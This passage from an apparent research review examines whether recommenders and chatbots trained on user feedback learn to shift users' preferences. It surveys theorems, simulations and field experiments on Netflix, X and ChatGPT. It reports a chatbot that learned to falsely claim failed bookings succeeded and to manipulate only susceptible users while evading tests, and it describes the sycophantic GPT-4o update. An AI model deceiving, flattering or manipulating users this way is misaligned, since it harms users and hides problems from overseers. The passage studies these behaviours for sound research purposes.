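The study then trained AI models on the choices. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. The study also trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on everyone's pooled answers. The gap between the two groups was only 5 points for this model, but it made more errors for every group, so a person's own past answers were more useful for predicting their choices than the pooled answers were.

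Models trained on one session and tested on later ones also became less accurate for the least stable participants as the number of questions since training increased. This rise in errors was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for those trained on the second. The experiment lasted little more than a week, and the participants, who had no medical role, made hypothetical choices, so it provides little evidence about changes over years.

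These models assumed that a person would go on choosing as before, so they did not forecast change. A model that did might do better with participants who relied increasingly on whichever fact they thought most important, because that trend could be projected forward. There would be less of a trend to project for participants whose priorities kept shifting. Carroll and colleagues' model of feed users did forecast changes, but the users were simulated.

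### What errors do to each view

People best predict how their preferences will change when the change recurs or many others have been through it. Even then, they predict its direction better than its size. Groups are easier to predict than individuals. Strohmaier and Messerli cite a finding that about a fifth of parents regret having children. A prospective parent can use that figure as a probability, but she can't infer from it which group she will be in. Fundamental changes that are new to the person and have few precedents are the hardest to forecast. For these changes, a designer or chooser should put little trust in a plan that depends on one predicted preference.

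Keeping options open protects people from these errors, but the errors also lead them to undervalue that protection. With α at 0.4, the home buyer thinks the right to choose on moving day is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.9 points, only about 0.8 more than the flat, so she refuses to give up 1 point for it. She buys the flat without it, which is really worth 5.1. The right to choose is really worth 9.3, or 4.2 more than the flat. Thunström and colleagues found something similar in their snack experiment, where more overconfident participants put less value on being able to change their minds.

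Forecasts matter even if present preferences govern, because a person who wants to bind her later self has to know how strongly that self will resist. If Alice makes her plans just after lunch, she may underestimate how much she will want a burger on Friday, and rely on willpower when she needs to give her assistant a firm instruction.

For someone who averages over her selves, projection bias has the same effect as giving the later self less weight. Suppose the woman choosing between two careers means to give her present self half the weight. If α is 0.4, her prediction of what her later self will want is 40 per cent present taste, so her present self actually gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70 per cent of the weight. Career A then beats career B by 8.2 to 6.9, although B would win by 7.5 to 7 with accurate forecasts. Under a rule that gives every possible self a veto, a single wrongly predicted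 self can block a policy that all the real ones would accept.

Designers who use the no-system baseline could ask users how their tastes would develop without the system. Users would probably predict too little change, so the baseline would stay close to their present tastes and bring back some of the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

Research on illness gives some support to the view that relies on reflection. When healthy people were asked to think carefully about how patients adapt, they made predictions closer to what patients report. But attempts to stop them focusing too narrowly on the illness moved their predictions further away, so reflection helps only if someone asks the right question. Diana's trainer could ask her to recall how she felt the last time it nudged her when she was tired. Someone considering a first child has no such memory, so an assistant advising them can offer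 only what other parents have reported.

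## Whether systems trained on people's reactions learn to change them

A system that predicts what people will click on can improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a measure of accuracy rewards both.

The worry that systems will take the second route combines three claims:

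- The objective rewards influence, so the highest-scoring policy changes people.
- Training finds such a policy.
- A deployed system follows such a policy and changes its users.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Proofs can support the first claim and simulations can support the second, but only evidence from real use can establish the third.

### When an objective rewards influence

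An influence incentive exists only when every best policy makes the person's preferences differ from what they would have been without the system. If leaving the person alone scores as well as any other policy, there is no such incentive, but training might still produce a policy that changes their preferences.

Carroll and colleagues prove that the real-time objective, which scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, creates this incentive under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem covers a deterministic setting in which a person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first. One particular action by the system permanently switches them to the second.

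Let r̄₁ be the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can earn without making the switch, and let r̄₂ be the average that some policy can earn after making it. The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the system takes into account. If r̄₂ is higher than r̄₁, every best policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough.

Suppose a feed earns 5 points a step from a user with her current preferences. Changing them takes one step, during which the feed earns nothing. After that, it earns 6 points a step.

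| Steps counted | Leave her alone | Change her at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 35 | 36 |
| 100 | 500 | 594 |

The feed loses points for changing her only once, but it gains an extra point at every later step. If the first step lost 1,000 points instead of earning nothing, changing her would still be worthwhile over 1,007 steps or more.

The theorem doesn't show that the change is bad for her, since a pupil who learns to love novels might also give higher scores for the rest of her life. It also sets no upper limit on the horizon needed, so a feed that counts only ten steps might have no incentive to change her. Finally, it compares scores from before and after the change as if they were on one scale, which is as hard to justify here as it was for Bob.

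### How far ahead a system counts

If a long horizon creates the incentive, a designer might use the shortest one possible. The myopic objective does this by choosing each action to maximise only the next score,

E[R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

according to the person's preferences at the time. A system gains nothing from making someone easier to please later if later scores don't count. It also has no reason to keep her preferences fixed. Krueger and colleagues think this is often better than rewarding a system for preserving preferences, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

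Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing three effects of shortening the horizon:

- It rules out some kinds of influence. If changing someone takes ten steps, a system with a five-step horizon cannot carry out the whole change during training.
- It makes other kinds less worthwhile, because the system has less time to recover the initial cost. In the table above, a feed that counts three steps leaves the user alone.
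- It hides the later costs of influence, so a system may do harm that a longer horizon would have discouraged.

Their clickbait example illustrates the last effect. Suppose a user gives these scores, and a single piece of clickbait leaves her permanently disillusioned:

| User's outlook | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned | 1 | 2 |

A myopic system always shows clickbait, because clickbait scores higher than news whatever her outlook. Over ten steps it earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 points, while showing only news would earn 50. A system that maximises its score over two steps starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 13 points and clickbait twice earns only 10. If it makes a new two-step plan after every item, it keeps showing news, because each plan starts with news. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to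 avoid clickbait.

A longer horizon therefore discourages influence that users come to regret, but encourages influence that raises their later scores. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users. They add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

Krueger and colleagues studied that difficulty. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. In experiments, they tested whether changing the training method could reveal an incentive that myopia had hidden.

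In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent trained to count only the current round should defect.

Simple learners almost always defected. Population-based training was then added, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents then often learned to cooperate. Each learner still optimised only for the current round, but selection favoured those whose earlier choices had led to a good score.

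Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, sometimes failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last choice mostly compares cooperating after cooperation with defecting after defection, and cooperation looks better in that comparison.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed that learned to predict clicks. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw returned more often. Over 20 trials, feeds with population-based training became accurate sooner than those with ordinary training, and their users' interests drifted faster and further. Among equally accurate feeds, population-based training changed users' interests more than ordinary training only when accuracy was above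 60 per cent. Below that level, it changed them less.

The researchers built drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that a training method can increase the drift. Some of the change was in who used the feed, and a feed that drives away unpredictable users becomes more accurate without altering anyone's preferences. Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

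### Feeds trained on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues (2022) compared a feed that considered only the user's next choice with one trained by reinforcement learning on long-run engagement. Their simulated users followed Bernheim and colleagues' theory, gradually adopting preferences that would make the available content more enjoyable. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a feed could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

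The table gives average total scores for what users picked, judged by three sets of preferences:

| Feed's objective | Preferences under this feed | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run sum of all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run feed earned 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one, but its users ended up with content that had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The myopic feed moved users in the same direction, though not as far. The long-run feed behaved similarly when it trained on a model of users learned from their past choices instead of on the simulated users themselves.

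This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can find a way to increase its reward by changing people. But Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a feed would act on the incentive to do so, so the result is not evidence that real feeds have such a way available.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer a test for whether influence on users explains what a system does. They compare its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies ever differ, the system exploits "user tampering". The myopic clickbait system harms the user but passes this test, because it would choose clickbait even if her trust never changed.

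In one simulation, a feed made 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and articles from the opposing side made the partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles. The feed learned to make the four partisans more partisan, giving up early clicks to get more later. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, whom it could not influence in this way. It also polarised simulated users it had not been trained on.

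A crude rule that recommended sources at random for ten steps and then kept to the most successful one earned about as many clicks as the polarising policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training still led to the polarising policy when a mostly harmless one was almost as good. But the result also suggests that a designer could forbid the polarising policy and lose few clicks.

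Their learning method also limits the result. They used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges towards the best policy, because the deep-learning versions common in industry might have settled on a good but harmless one. So the experiment is better evidence of which policy is best in this small world than of what an industrial feed would learn.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

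In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

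The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, decisions about risky behaviour and political questions. In the first experiments, every simulated user was prone to reward bad responses. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to encourage harmful habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of dangerous choices and agree with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

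They then made the personal-problems setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved harmfully only with them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user), so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

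Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding examples from safety training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and began discouraging users from booking instead.

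These results are strong evidence that training can teach systems to exploit ratings, but weaker evidence that it teaches them to change preferences. The users with harmful habits already wanted encouragement, and the travellers wanted a ticket throughout. The case closest to preference change is the one about risky decisions, in which undecided users became much more likely to make the harmful choice. But leaving out the risks misled them about an option and did not necessarily change what they valued.

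Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so the result is poor evidence against the horizon theorem.

### Training on real reactions

Later work with real users has confirmed that systems can learn to exploit the ratings they are trained on. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to attract "Love Reactions". Users had often given these reactions to affectionate farewells, and the version trained with the most weight on the reactions said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its responses, up from 0.72 per cent. Giving the reactions less weight limited the problem.

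The developers of the chat models in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) chose not to use predicted user reactions as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and to skip it when the model asked a useful clarifying question. The developers still use the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. In both products, training on reactions could reward habits that earn approval without improving the answers. But more farewells or flattery would not necessarily change what users want.

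*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender that learns directly from user feedback. It argues that this makes the system less likely to exploit errors in a separate reward model, because the feedback reflects real preferences. In its trials, watch time rose by 0.61 per cent with direct feedback and 0.54 per cent with the reward model. Watch time could have risen because recommendations improved or because users' tastes changed, and these figures can't show which.

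Researchers still disagree about how much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on people's preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's existing high-scoring answers. Training could therefore strengthen a tendency that it did not create. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that raters tend to favour answers that match a user's views. But it also cites a study that found sycophancy in models before preference training, and a later attempt that did not find it in OpenAI's untuned models.

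### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed system began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the update's sycophancy only partly to user ratings. The update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour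 agreeable answers.

Before release, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode shows that a system can please people in ways its developers later judge to be bad for them, but it does not show that the model changed what its users wanted. Users may have liked agreement all along, in which case the model would have learned an existing taste from their ratings. The full release lasted only a few days, and OpenAI's account contains no comparison of users' preferences before and after. To detect a change, researchers would have to give the update to some users at random,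 return everyone to the same model and see whether the two groups then wanted different things.

Sycophancy tests can't settle this question either. The benchmarks in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, repeats a user's opinion or protects the user's self-image. All of them score the model's responses, and none measures what users later want.

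In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if users tire of flattery, as they tire of clickbait. But if flattery makes people want more of it, their long-term satisfaction may be high because the chatbot has changed what they want.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction, so that developers can reward some behaviours and penalise others. This would help developers notice users who later lose trust or stop returning. It would help less with someone like converted Bob, who keeps coming back and is glad he changed.

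## What experiments show about recommendation feeds and users' preferences

It is hard to measure whether deployed feeds change what people want, because people can only watch what they come across, and the feed largely controls that. Suppose a woman watches half of the gardening videos an app offers her and a fifth of the political ones. If the app offers 20 of each, she watches 10 gardening videos and 4 political ones. If it then offers 10 gardening videos and 30 political ones, she watches 5 gardening videos and 6 political ones. She now watches more political videos than gardening videos, although she still watches the same share of each kind she is offered.

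The share of offered videos that she watches is a better guide to her tastes than her total viewing, but it can also mislead. If the app gets better at picking political videos, she may start watching a third of them without being any more interested in politics. To tell whether tastes had changed, researchers would have to return randomly assigned groups to the same system before comparing their choices, as with the GPT-4o update, or ask everyone the same questions. Even then, the groups might differ only in what they know, since someone who has discovered a good channel may keep watching it without wanting anything new.

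### Varying what Netflix recommends

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Netflix varied its recommendations for five weeks. For each of eight randomly chosen groups of about a million users each, Netflix replaced a random selection of recommended titles with more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted programmes.

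They used the results to check a model of viewing that they had built from the records of about 2 million American users. Simplified slightly, the appeal of title j to user i on day t is

u = A_it · B_j + β_j × (1 if Netflix recommends j to the user, otherwise 0) + chance.

A_it is a list of numbers representing the user's current tastes, and B_j is a matching list for the title. Their product is how much the user likes the title, and β_j is the boost the title gets from being recommended. When Netflix made some titles less prominent, the model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they watched.

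According to the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. The people to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who gets no recommendation. The boost that a recommendation gives an average user explains only 6.8 per cent of this gap. Another 51.3 per cent exists because the people who get the recommendation would have been more likely to watch the title anyway, and 41.9 per cent because the recommendation has a larger effect on them.

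The model therefore separates salience from liking at a given moment, but it can't show whether salience later changes liking. A recommendation may make someone aware of a title or suggest that it will suit them, and β_j combines the two effects. The model also estimates people's tastes from what they have watched. If a recommendation leads someone to watch a baking contest, the model's estimate of how much they like baking may rise, whether the programme created that taste or only revealed it. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these explanations.

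To settle this, Netflix would have to stop varying the recommendations before measuring what people watch. It would give all eight groups the same kind of homepage and see whether people who had been offered more films still chose more films.

### Feeds and political attitudes

Experiments on politics come closer to a fair test, because researchers can ask everyone the same questions whatever their feeds contained. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which list posts by date. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them less engaged, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

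Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, also found that what people watched changed more than their attitudes did. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of the experiments, participants first answered a survey that included questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later, they watched an opening video on the topic and repeatedly chose the next video from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the others, the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides.

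The one-sided recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their answers to a second survey. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed people fixed sequences of videos, and only some sequences became more extreme. They again found little support for the idea that recommendations radicalise people.

Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The two sets of recommendations were also fairly similar. Someone choosing at random would have stayed on the same side three times in four with one set and half the time with the other. The opening video, which Liu and colleagues assigned at random, did affect moderates' attitudes, so the videos could persuade some people. The experiments are good evidence that one-sided recommendations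 do not quickly convert large numbers of viewers, but they provide little evidence about the effects of years of exposure or about small groups who are easily influenced. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), adds that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found that reordering people's feeds on X changed how they felt about the opposing party within ten days. They developed a way to reorder feeds without the platform's help and tested it on 1,256 participants during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party higher in some people's feeds and lower in others', without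 removing any. Northeastern University reports a small effect in both directions: participants rated the opposing party about 2 points colder on a 100-point scale when these posts were more prominent, and about 2 points warmer when they were less prominent.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment on X. They recruited active American users and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, assigning the feed at random. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had been using the algorithmic feed. The study could therefore measure both what happens when people start using the algorithm and what happens when they stop. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey gave these results:

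| Result at the end | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (per cent) | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively (per cent) | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

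Switching to the algorithm moved people's views in a conservative direction on all three measures, but switching away from it had no significant effect on any of them. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the opposing party.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed had 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, so their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

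### Why null and positive results can both be right

This suggests one reason why the experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect. Suppose starting to use an algorithm raises support for some policy from 20 to 25 per cent, and support stays there because people keep following the accounts they found. An experiment that switches the algorithm off will then find no effect, even though the algorithm caused the 5-point rise. Researchers would see the effect only in people who had not used the algorithm before the experiment.

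The table fits this explanation, because on all three measures people who had used the algorithm throughout answered similarly to people who had just switched to it. But participants had originally chosen their own feeds, and those who prefer a chronological feed may react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known differences, but accept that unmeasured traits could explain part of the result. They also inferred that the effect lasts rather than observing it directly, since no group switched the algorithm on and then off again.

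Duration alone does not explain the different results. A 23-minute session may be too short to change anyone's politics, but Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the opposing party in ten days, while seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not change those feelings. Piccardi and colleagues singled out the posts most likely to arouse hostility, whereas X's algorithm changed the general mix of posts.

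The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that opinions about current issues may shift faster than political identities. Researchers who measured only party loyalty would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

None of these results clearly shows a fundamental preference change. Someone's view of the Trump investigations depends partly on what they believe prosecutors have done, and a feed with fewer news reports and more posts by activists could change those beliefs. Policy priorities are closer to preferences, but a person who keeps reading about crime may give it more priority only because they think it has become more common.

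Even new follows are ambiguous evidence of preference change. A user may follow an activist because the feed gave them a taste for such posts, or because it introduced them to someone they would always have liked. Participants also answered the final survey while still using their assigned feeds, so their answers can't show whether the new attitudes would last without continued exposure.

### A campaign that changed what the recommender learned

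A temporary change to a feed can have lasting effects because the system learns from how people respond to the change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an example from one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

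Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the second, and 2.18 per cent more overall. The increase in night use shrank after the campaign but was still 3.6 per cent eight weeks later. Only 18 per cent of the first group had received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second.

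Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The reminders gave these users something to respond to, and the recommender then offered them more entertainment. The feeds support this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games, anime and sport took up a larger share of the first group's recommendations, and books and cars a smaller one. In general, the categories that gained most were those that often appeared alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of people who liked those videos.

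To separate the recommender's behaviour from the users', Luo and colleagues use the identity

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users watch.

Users in the second group received about 17.5 game videos a day and watched 6.5 of them, or 37.3 per cent. During the campaign, the first group received 7.3 per cent more game videos than the second and watched 10 per cent more. The first group therefore watched about 38.2 per cent of the game videos it received, a share about 2.5 per cent higher than the second group's. Most of the extra viewing came from the larger number of recommendations.

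The small rise in the share could mean that people had come to like games more, or that the recommender had become better at choosing games for them. Luo and colleagues favour the second explanation. If the celebrities had worked as advertisements, the share should have risen most for content related to celebrities, but it rose across almost all categories with no clear pattern. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not affect, stayed the same, so there is little sign that users had become more attached to the platform in general.

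This is reasonable evidence that the recommender learned from the campaign, but it doesn't show that people's tastes stayed the same. If the reminders had made users want more entertainment, they would have watched more of it, and the recommender would have responded by offering more. One test was meant to show that the effect was largest among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had most to learn about them. But the differences between these users and those who had received the most were not statistically significant.

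The experiment also shows that measuring people's behaviour after a campaign ends is not enough to tell whether their own tastes have changed. The two groups still had different feeds after the boost ended, because the recommender had learned different things about them. To test for a change in tastes, the platform would have had to offer both groups the same videos.

### Simulated feedback loops

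Simulations let researchers repeat the cycle of recommendation, choice and retraining many times, which is difficult on a real platform. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated this cycle using data on real Amazon purchases. They found that feedback loops led individual shoppers to buy a wider variety of products, while purchases overall became concentrated on fewer products.

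Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, then qualified the first of these findings, using data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. Their simulated users follow a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise choose for themselves. Users with a higher adoption rate finished with more varied consumption. But when the adoption rate stayed the same, each user's consumption became less varied over time. These invented variety scores show how both can be true:

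| Adoption rate | Early in the simulation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 40 |
| High | 70 | 55 |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that recommendations broaden people's consumption, although variety falls in both rows.

The results depend on how the simulated users choose when they ignore the recommender. In both simulations, 40 per cent of a user's options are generally popular items, 40 per cent are items she has often chosen before, and 20 per cent are random items that are new to her. She is more likely to pick options with a higher value of

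V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + chance.

Here, s is the item's popularity, G measures how concentrated her past choices are, and λ sets how much rarity adds to an item's appeal. The term c, her average number of past choices, is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect which one she picks.

The formula has no term for the kind of item. A jazz lover and a metal fan with the same G would give any song the same value, apart from chance. Listening to more jazz can put more jazz among a user's options, but the formula doesn't include the possibility of coming to like it. Barlacchi and colleagues present this rule as a baseline that is more realistic than choosing at random or by popularity alone.

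The 2026 simulation is useful partly because it leaves out changes in taste. It shows that a feedback loop can make consumption less varied even when tastes stay the same, so less varied viewing on a real platform is not enough to show that users' preferences have narrowed. Other simulations, such as the one of a news feed whose users became more interested in every topic it showed them, assume that exposure changes tastes, so they can't test whether it does.

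The difference between these assumptions matters: Barlacchi and colleagues cite research in which the choice of user model significantly changed the predicted diversity. To decide which model fits real users, researchers would need to know how people choose from the same options after different feeds have shaped their viewing.

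## What experiments show about chatbots and users' preferences

Researchers can test chatbots more cleanly than feeds, because they can give people different conversations and then offer everyone the same choice, such as whether to talk to a person or an AI next time. As with feeds, though, the groups may choose differently only because they have learned different things.

### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

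Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran three studies with 1,951 people in total, followed by a longer trial. The first study was a survey. The other two were experiments in which participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their preference. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI and human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive.

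Afterwards, participants chose between an AI and a human stranger for the next time they had such an experience. In the group that had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose the AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The sizes of the groups also show what these 944 people had wanted before the chat:

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before the chat (per cent) | Chose AI for next time (per cent) |
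|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7 | 70.1 |
| Human stranger | 62.2 | 45.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again, but the share choosing the AI hardly rose among people who had talked to one. Most of the difference between the two groups arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again. The experiments can't show exactly how much each kind of conversation contributed, because every participant had one or the other and the wording of the question changed slightly between the two times it was asked.

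Much of the change probably came from learning. Before the chat, people's choices depended mainly on how supportive and how judgemental they expected each partner to be. Afterwards, on a seven-point scale, those who talked to an AI rated it 1.07 points more supportive than they had expected, and those who talked to a stranger rated the stranger 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. If someone avoids strangers only because she expects them to judge her, and finds that they don't, her new choice reflects a derived preference change, because she still wants a listener who won't judge her.

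The experiments also suggest a limit to how far developers can trust ratings, which can depend on what the user wanted beforehand as well as on what the chatbot wrote. People who had asked for an AI and got one were about 1.2 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than people who had asked for an AI and got a human. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI mostly rated the conversation no better than people rated human listeners. But the researchers found no difference in empathy, as scored by a language model, between the AI's messages to people who had wanted an AI and its messages to people who hadn't.

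### A month of daily conversations

In the longer trial, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said who they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one answer.

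| Assigned topic | Would choose a chatbot, start and end (per cent) | Would choose a human, start and end (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 → 43.2 | 82.6 → 72.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9 → 34.4 | 80.5 → 75.1 |
| Non-personal | 20.2 → 19.0 | 83.1 → 81.6 |

Over the whole sample, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. Both changes are small, at about 0.12 standard deviations. The topics differed more. The share choosing a chatbot rose by 12.8 percentage points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, and the share choosing a human fell by 8.8 points more. After adjusting for people's first answers, Shi and colleagues estimate that the odds of choosing a chatbot were three times as high in the personal group, and the odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high. In the open-ended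 group, which was closest to ordinary use, the rise for chatbots was statistically significant but the fall for humans was not.

Familiarity with ChatGPT doesn't explain the difference, because the non-personal group also used it every day. Dropout might explain part of it. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, and the three groups differed at the start by more than chance would usually produce. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to leave the personal group, those who stayed would have been unusually open to it.

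People also only said whom they would choose. Someone who stopped choosing a human may have switched to the "no preference" option. Nearly three-quarters of the group that had personal conversations for a month still said they would choose a human.

Shi and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end, and people whose chatbot more often expressed empathy were less likely to choose a human. But the researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random. People who were already starting to like the chatbot may have told it more about their troubles, which prompted more validation and empathy.

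### Why the same trial also found no effect

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the same 981 people in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They report on four other outcomes: loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it. In the paper's updated version, they found that neither the assigned topic nor the choice between text and voice had a significant effect on any of the four.

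The two reports are compatible because they measure different things. A woman may decide she would now take a quarrel with her sister to a chatbot, yet still see her friends as often as before and feel no lonelier. Stated preferences may change before habits do, in which case four weeks was too short to see the later changes, or the new preference may never affect what people do. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, and the absence of a significant effect doesn't rule out a small one.

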